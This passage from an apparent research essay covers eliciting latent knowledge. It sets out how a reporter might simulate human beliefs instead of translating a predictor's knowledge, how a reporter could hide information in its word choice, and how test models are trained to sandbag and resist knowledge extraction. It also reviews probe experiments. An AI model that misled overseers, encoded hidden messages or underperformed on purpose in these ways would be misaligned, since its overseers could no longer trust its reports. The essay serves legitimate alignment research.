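By contrast, the predictor could get the video right without keeping track of a person who stays hidden in a cupboard and never affects the video. *Is ELK enough?* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge") builds its main example around a fact that the predictor likewise may not need to track. A plan tampers with all the vault's sensors so that, for the rest of the plan, they receive what they would have recorded if nobody had done anything. Once the tampering has begun, someone may or may not steal the diamond.

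An efficient predictor no longer needs to track the real diamond, because that diamond does not affect the sensors. It can reuse its diamond variable for the diamond in the false recordings, which behaves as the real one would have if left alone, and its predictions remain perfect. A reporter that faithfully translates this variable will output that the diamond is in the vault, even if the plan results in the diamond being stolen.

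The two predictors compare as follows:

| Standard | Number of people, from atoms | Place of the diamond, after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes | Yes, if the activations preserve the plan |
| Storage | No | No |
| Derivability | Depends on the measure of speed | Only if the plan's outcome is easy to work out |
| Use | Probably | No |

A decoder might produce the right answer in both cases, but one that finds the stolen diamond computes something new in a much stronger sense than one that counts people. It has to work out for itself what happens after the tampering, while the decoder that counts people summarizes events the predictor has already worked out.

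The predictor's shortcut depends on the sensors remaining under false control, so the predictor still has to know that they will. We could therefore ask whether anyone has tampered with them. *Is ELK enough?* responds with another example, in which the plan builds a second AI system that is smarter than the predictor and will keep the recordings looking normal by means the predictor can't foresee. Similarly, we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat us at chess without being able to predict his moves. The predictor might then have no variable for tampering either, and we would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI system that *could* tamper. In each example, some question would reveal the problem, but we may not know in advance which one to ask.

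A commenter objected that an AI system can't exploit facts that it doesn't know. The objection holds if one system does everything, but the planner may be separate from the predictor and may have chosen the plan because of what happens to the diamond. The reply in the discussion was to let the reporter see the planner's activations as well, or to have the planner and predictor share most of their layers. The post's author agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a system, but they are still a warning for anyone who can inspect only the predictor.

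### What should translation cost?

If a model knows only what it uses, the cost of translating its knowledge may have a limit. Christiano and colleagues argue that translation can become arbitrarily complex as predictors grow, because each further layer between human concepts and the predictor's variables may add work. But Christiano distinguishes this from being arbitrarily complex *relative to the predictor*. A reporter that always had 0.1% of the predictor's complexity would also grow without limit. He sees some hope for a bound of this form:

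cost of translation ≤ cost of the predictor's relevant computation + cost of the human's concepts

The relevant computation is the part of the predictor that uses the fact to help produce a good prediction. A natural argument for the bound is that this part must already turn the predictor's representation of the fact, however strange, into an effect on the prediction. A reporter could copy or reuse that part and then connect the result to a human concept. The amount of computation needed for this last step would depend on the concept, not on the size of the predictor.

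The room of atoms easily meets the bound on running time, since one pass through the atoms takes far less computation than simulating them. Description length is more of a problem, as another example from Christiano and colleagues shows. They imagine people who live in Conway's Game of Life, see only the number of live cells in large areas, and think in terms of moving objects. A cell's next state depends only on whether it is alive and how many of its eight neighbours are, so a table with 18 yes-or-no entries contains all the rules. But to find an object, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up.

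If that pattern fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells and has no simpler description, storing it takes about a million bits. The people's own concept may be as simple as "a thing that moves diagonally", so neither the rules nor the concept accounts for those bits. Checking for the pattern still takes little time compared with running the predictor, because the check looks at each of the pattern's cells once, while the predictor updates them all at every step.

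There are two ways to defend the bound here. First, a predictor must know the rules and also which starting positions are likely. If the objects are common, this knowledge may already include their patterns, much as a good predictor of our own world needs to know a lot about people. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor could instead assume a simple starting state from which complicated things develop. Second, a short program could search for patterns that behave as the people's objects do. That keeps the description short, but the search could take far longer than the prediction itself.

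Even if a translator takes little compute to run, someone still has to discover which function of the activations corresponds to "person". Christiano hopes that learning the predictor and the translator together won't be much harder than learning the predictor alone. But Christiano and colleagues describe the worst cases for interpretability as those in which identifying a human concept is more complex than the original predictor. In those cases, a reporter can easily invent the structure that researchers are looking for.

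The bound is also vague because it depends on a vague standard for what a model knows. Christiano concedes that this notion of knowledge isn't well defined, and says that arguments for the impossibility of eliciting knowledge often rely on cases where it is unclear whether the model knows. That is a fair reply to some of these arguments. But if we deny that the model knew the answer whenever translation takes a lot of computation, the bound becomes true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about how hard translation is.

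The bound also allows the reporter to do a lot of computation. In the room of atoms, the presence of people affects the prediction through a large part of the simulation, so the relevant computation may be most of the predictor. A reporter with that much computation could translate, but it could also use the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe.

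## Do penalties on complexity or computation select an honest reporter?

An honest reporter, which translates the predictor's information, can give the same answers throughout training as a reporter that computes what a person would believe, so researchers have looked for differences in their complexity and computation. If honest reporters were always simpler or needed less computation, a penalty on complexity or computation during training would select them.

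### Two reporters with the same training loss

In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the reporter has to say whether the diamond is really there, even if someone tampers with the camera. The obvious way to train it is on cases that people can understand and label. For example, a weak AI system could operate the vault, tampering with the camera only in ways that anyone watching would notice. The developers hope the reporter will stay honest when a stronger system carries out plans that nobody can follow.

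To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues treat both the predictor and people's understanding of the world as Bayes nets, sets of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor takes a plan and the first part of a video, works out how likely each possible value of its other variables is, and uses these probabilities to predict the rest of the video. For each human concept, the direct translator has a function that computes it from the predictor's variables. The human simulator takes only the plan and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

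Both reporters answer all the training questions correctly, so they have the same loss. They disagree only about plans that fool people, and the training data can't include such plans because nobody could label them correctly. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to reduce these errors, such as penalizing an answer only when it is clearly worse than an alternative, but even with perfect labels the two reporters would have the same loss.

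AI assistants could help people label harder cases, but the reporter could then learn to simulate a person with assistants. In the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited solutions to the problem, the researchers say they suspect that better data can't solve it and that training has to take the reporter's internal structure into account. The penalties do this:

total loss = loss on the training questions + λ × penalty

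The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both reporters have the same loss on the questions, so training should favour the one with the smaller penalty.

The 2021 report does not define the problem formally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes it as designing a training strategy that produces a capable AI system that honestly reports its beliefs. The paper formalizes the problem with causal diagrams and derives impossibility results.

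### Complexity

The human simulator needs a model of everything people know that bears on the questions, including how their concepts relate. The direct translator only needs to know how the predictor represents each concept. A penalty on complexity, such as the sum of the squares of the reporter's weights, might therefore favor the translator. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The translator would then need to translate only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

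A complexity penalty can fail because the simulator's complexity depends only on people, while the translator's also depends on the predictor. In the Game of Life example, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells in each object. Christiano and colleagues expect people's own rules for how objects behave to grow more slowly. If so, the simulator is simpler for large enough objects, and the penalty selects it.

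They admit that the complexity of a translator for a physics-based predictor couldn't grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But they think translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks. The penalty on the simulator may also be smaller than it seems, because a predictor that forecasts what people do must already contain a model of them, which the reporter could reuse.

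### Computation time

The human simulator has to infer from the video what probably happened before it can answer even one question. The direct translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. A penalty on computation time might therefore favour the translator, and the advantage could be greater with a larger predictor, which does more inference that the translator can reuse.

But the translator may also have to look at more variables as the predictor grows. Suppose its cost is always 1% of the predictor's, while the simulator's cost stays at 100 units:

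| Predictor's cost | Direct translator | Human simulator | Smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | Translator |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | Simulator |

The units could be steps of computation or bits of description. Christiano hoped for a bound on how much computation translation needs relative to the predictor, and a translator that uses 1% as many units as the predictor could easily satisfy it. In the last row, the penalty still favors the simulator, because it compares the translator with the simulator and not with the predictor.

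The simulator's computation time of 100 steps depends on the training questions. If some of them required difficult inference, the simulator might need 5,000 steps to answer as accurately as the translator, and the translator would have the lower total loss even in the last row. A simulator that stopped after 100 steps would make mistakes. With λ at 0.001, the translator's extra 900 steps add 0.9 to its total loss, so its total is still lower if the simulator's mistakes add more than 0.9 to the simulator's loss.

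Such questions are hard to find. People have to be sure of the answer, the predictor has to have worked it out, and the simulator must be unable to get it with little computation. A question about an encrypted message meets the first condition if the person who wrote the message supplies the label, but the predictor probably can't decrypt it either, so both reporters fail. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone will design a suitable set of questions, and they were more hopeful about overcoming this counterexample than the one for complexity.

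### Early and late variables

A predictor computes what happens in the vault before it computes what the camera shows. The human simulator needs the finished video, while the direct translator can use variables that the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing the reporter for all the computation used to produce the activations it reads. They compare this to attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the ones attached to earlier layers. The penalty also has to include the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and recomputing the rest.

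In one of their examples, a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips, so people watching the video eventually realize what happened. The translator can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until it has determined whether the video will contain a clue.

With the largest predictor in the table, suppose the theft is settled after 60% of the predictor's computation. The translator then uses 60,000 + 1,000 = 61,000 units and the simulator uses 100,000 + 100 = 100,100. The translator now uses less computation in total, although it does ten times as much of its own as the simulator does.

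However, a dishonest reporter can answer "safe" without waiting for the whole video, as soon as it finds a good argument that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. Suppose that in some training cases it can tell what people will believe halfway through the predictor's computation, before it can tell what really happens. It then uses only 50,000 units of the predictor's computation plus its own. If its own computation takes 100 units, the total is more than 10,000 units lower than the translator's. The shortcut never gives a wrong answer in training because people's beliefs about the training cases are correct.

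The shortcut fails when a competent robber first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the robber controls the camera, the reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it answers "safe" before the predictor has computed whether the robber takes the diamond.

### Working with many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might decide whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would be meaningless with a different predictor. The human simulator only needs to find the video and the plan, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter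 gives plausible answers.

They justify this in terms of description length. If we already know how people understand the world, a translator that relates their concepts to the predictor's variables also reveals a lot about the predictor. The translator's parameters can then help describe the predictor, so describing both together may take little more than describing the predictor alone. A simulator reveals almost nothing about the predictor, so its parameters don't shorten the predictor's description.

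A dishonest reporter can avoid the penalty by storing a copy of the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a random part of the predictor against the copy and gives a nonsensical answer if they differ. Otherwise it simulates a human. This reporter works with only one predictor, and the checks take little computation. Storing the copy makes the reporter more complex, but not by much if the predictor applies a few simple rules an enormous number of times, as in the Game of Life. The translator may still be complicated in that case, so the simulator with the stored copy can still be selected over it.

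### Answers that don't fit together

A human simulator's answers may look reasonable one at a time but form strange patterns when people compare them. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber tries to steal the diamond. The vault's AI system may stop the robber, or it may tamper with the sensors so that the diamond only appears safe. People think each outcome has a 1% chance. But the predictor has learned that tampering has a 49% chance when the plan has a certain harmless-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory.

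For plans with this feature, the direct translator reports a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the system stops the robber, and it treats the two as independent. The simulator bases its answers on the predicted videos, about half of which show the diamond in place. People would consider the two explanations equally likely, so the simulator reports about a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the system stopped the robber. Because either alone would explain the video, it reports less than a 1% chance that both happened, compared with about 6% if they were independent. People could notice this negative correlation across many inputs and penalize it.

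A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the correlation. It would need information about where people's expectations are wrong, and the direct way to get it is to run the predictor on many inputs, which takes a lot of computation. But a model only twice as large as the human model might reveal many of the same errors. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human model, using this intermediate model takes almost no computation compared with running the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call their argument here "very far from watertight" and think some other consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage.

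Of the approaches using penalties, Christiano and colleagues were most optimistic about combining this kind of check with penalties on computation time and late variables. They didn't expect the combination to select a purely honest reporter, but hoped that even a dishonest one would have to include direct translation among its tools, alongside shortcuts like the one about the camera. People could then look for knowledge that helps them do well at the same penalized task, and keep the translator while dropping the shortcuts. They thought the penalties could plausibly be improved enough for this, but put the chance below 50%.

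### Activations as a random seed

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the contest's 197 proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them. Several proposals rewarded reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is happening in the world. Suppose the video is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen. The human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different ones. Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's activations therefore seems to favour the translator.

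But a simulator can also vary its answers with the activations. It can compute which situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, then use the activations as a random seed to pick one. The changes in its answers then have nothing to do with the diamond. The same problem affects tests of activation verbalizers that keep the text the same and change the target's knowledge. We have to check that the new answer is correct, because a changed answer doesn't show that the verbalizer read the right information.

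Other proposals were meant to rule out random answers by rewarding the reporter if its answers help a second AI system, for example to guess the predictor's activations. But the reporter could hide information for the second system in its choice of words. Even if the developers prevent this, the reporter might encode the information in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about what is happening on the far side of the Moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that only this more elaborate encoding could defeat.

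Other proposals involve training a sequence of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors and penalizing only the change from one reporter to the next. Training would start in the first row of the table, where the translator's penalty is lowest, in the hope that small updates keep it honest. But a predictor may develop a completely new way of making predictions. A translator for the new method could incur a large penalty from the start, even while the method has little influence on the predictions. Adding a human simulator for that part alone may then incur a smaller penalty, which would make the reporter a mixture of the two.

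The prize results also discuss training a model to imitate increasingly careful human judges, telling it how careful each one is, in the hope that it will extrapolate to a perfect judge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight, then conditioning it on an ideal evaluator when it is in use. The objection from 2022 is that a model can learn how judgments depend on the level of care without learning what is true. Such a model might behave badly when given a level of care that no real judge could reach, because its training doesn't determine the answer there.

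The Alignment Research Center has since moved towards explaining how neural networks work. Its executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that the agenda is to find mechanistic explanations of the networks' behaviour and use them to detect and address misalignment.

### A cheap probe can read the wrong variable

These penalties resemble some of the measures researchers use for probes. A penalty on complexity plays the same role as the part of a description length that encodes the probe. A penalty on computation time resembles a time limit on description length, or V-information with a family *V* that contains only fast predictors. Such measures can help show how much work a decoder does, but a reporter that does little work isn't necessarily honest.

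A small change to the XOR example shows this. Let *d* be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and *c* be 1 if it appears on camera. Suppose the predictor's activations are (*a*, *b*, *c*), and *d* is *a* XOR *b*. In every training case, the camera shows what is there, so *c* equals *d*. A linear probe can predict the labels perfectly by copying *c*. An MLP probe could compute *d* from *a* and *b*, but it would need more parameters and more computation, so both penalties favour the linear probe.

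The linear probe would also do well on most tests for reading out. Its description is short, it can't memorize many random labels, and the V-information for logistic regression is 1 bit. Changing *c* changes the predicted video, so an intervention would show that the predictor uses this activation. The probe is reading an answer that the network has computed, but the answer is about the camera. If someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera, *c* is 1 and *d* is 0, so the probe gives the wrong answer.

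If the activations also contained *d*, a probe could copy *c* or *d* equally easily, so a penalty on complexity or computation wouldn't favor either. With a larger predictor, a limit on computation might even exclude the honest reporter. In the last row of the table, a limit of 500 steps would allow the simulator, which needs 100, and rule out the translator, which needs 1,000.

A verbalizer makes simulation cheaper still, because description length doesn't count what it learned in pretraining about what people believe.

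### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used probes to test a simpler version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In one task, the model had to say whether a sum was correct, and in Bob's prompts it learned to accept a sum only if the first digit of the result was one too high. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets produced 96 quirky models.

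The experimenters trained linear probes on Alice's prompts from the easiest quarter of the dataset and tested them on Bob's prompts from the hardest quarter, ranking difficulty by a measure such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because these are the same in training. This is like the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, with Bob's wrong answers in place of mistaken human beliefs.

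The best method trained a probe on pairs of activations, one from the prompt followed by "true" and one from the prompt followed by "false" (or similar words). The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. The ceiling was 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers. By the paper's calculation, the best method recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It recovered 89% when the probe did not have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones.

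Probes on middle layers usually still gave the correct answer in Bob's prompts, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, measured on the same kind of questions as in training. This rule is a simple form of the penalty on late variables, and it helped here.

The paper also tested probes that learn without labels by looking for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, which is a small consistency check. One of them, contrast-consistent search, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

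The experiment is encouraging, but its setting is easier than the vault problem in important ways. Each quirky model was also trained to answer Alice's questions correctly, which favored keeping the correct answer available. Bob's rules were artificial, and the probes' training did not reward learning them. All the probes were linear, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when an honest reporter needs much more computation than a dishonest one. Models with all their weights fine-tuned were also somewhat harder to probe than models with small, restricted changes, with the share that the best method recovered falling from 76% to 69% in a comparison that left out the largest model.

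### From easy questions to hard ones

Later studies have found less reliable generalization. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* concluded that probes for true statements can generalize reasonably well with limited supervision. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) looked for where this generalization fails. They used statements that take progressively more steps to check, from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many of five cities are in Germany.

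On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe trained on the simplest statements was almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. But from layers 4 to 10, it got nearly every statement containing "not" backwards. It had mostly learned a combination of truth and grammar that works only for statements without a negation. In the middle layers, the probe worked for both kinds. Choosing the earliest good layer would have picked a layer where the probe fails on negated statements, so an early variable can also be the wrong one.

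The probes did worse on counting. At layer 25, a probe trained on claims about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims about five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city claims themselves. So the activations held useful information about the harder claims, but training on the easier ones didn't enable the probe to use it. The probe trained on five-city claims may also have done part of the counting itself. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still on equations with three.

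Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probes found, sometimes to one almost at right angles to the original. With these instructions, probes trained on simple arithmetic transferred better to simple facts, but the harder tasks remained difficult. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, used only the last token, and did not check whether the models could answer the questions. Their harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the drop.

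*No Answer Needed* (2025) found a similar limit with a different kind of probe, which predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. A direction learned from trivia questions worked on several other datasets but stayed near chance on school mathematics problems, however many training examples the probe had. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that language models themselves, when trained on easier questions, did not consistently improve on harder ones.

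Probes can also follow an opinion instead of the truth, which is closer to human simulation. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and added a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. These included probes trained on easy comparisons of numbers, probes trained without labels, and methods that only prompt the model. Irrelevant changes to punctuation or tense reduced accuracy much less.

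A check for consistency doesn't prevent this. Someone who agrees with a statement usually disagrees with its negation, so a character's opinion passes the check just as the truth does. In another experiment, the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, but almost every method's predictions matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. That included the probe trained on number comparisons, whose training labels were all correct.

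The same kind of probe did better at detecting malicious computer commands. Trained only on number comparisons, it had an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.67 on the 8B model. A method trained on a balanced set of commands reached 0.75 on the 8B model. Canavan and colleagues warn that developers may not notice such failures, because these methods are most useful where nobody has correct labels to test them.

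In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built test models closer to the original problem. Quirky models give wrong answers when a certain name appears, but these models deliberately underperform when they think the overseer doesn't know the answer, and comply otherwise. The researchers also trained them to resist attempts to extract what they know, while keeping their knowledge advantage over the overseer. The strongest model resists much better than earlier test models. An overseer training a probe on it would have labels mainly for questions that the model answers honestly.
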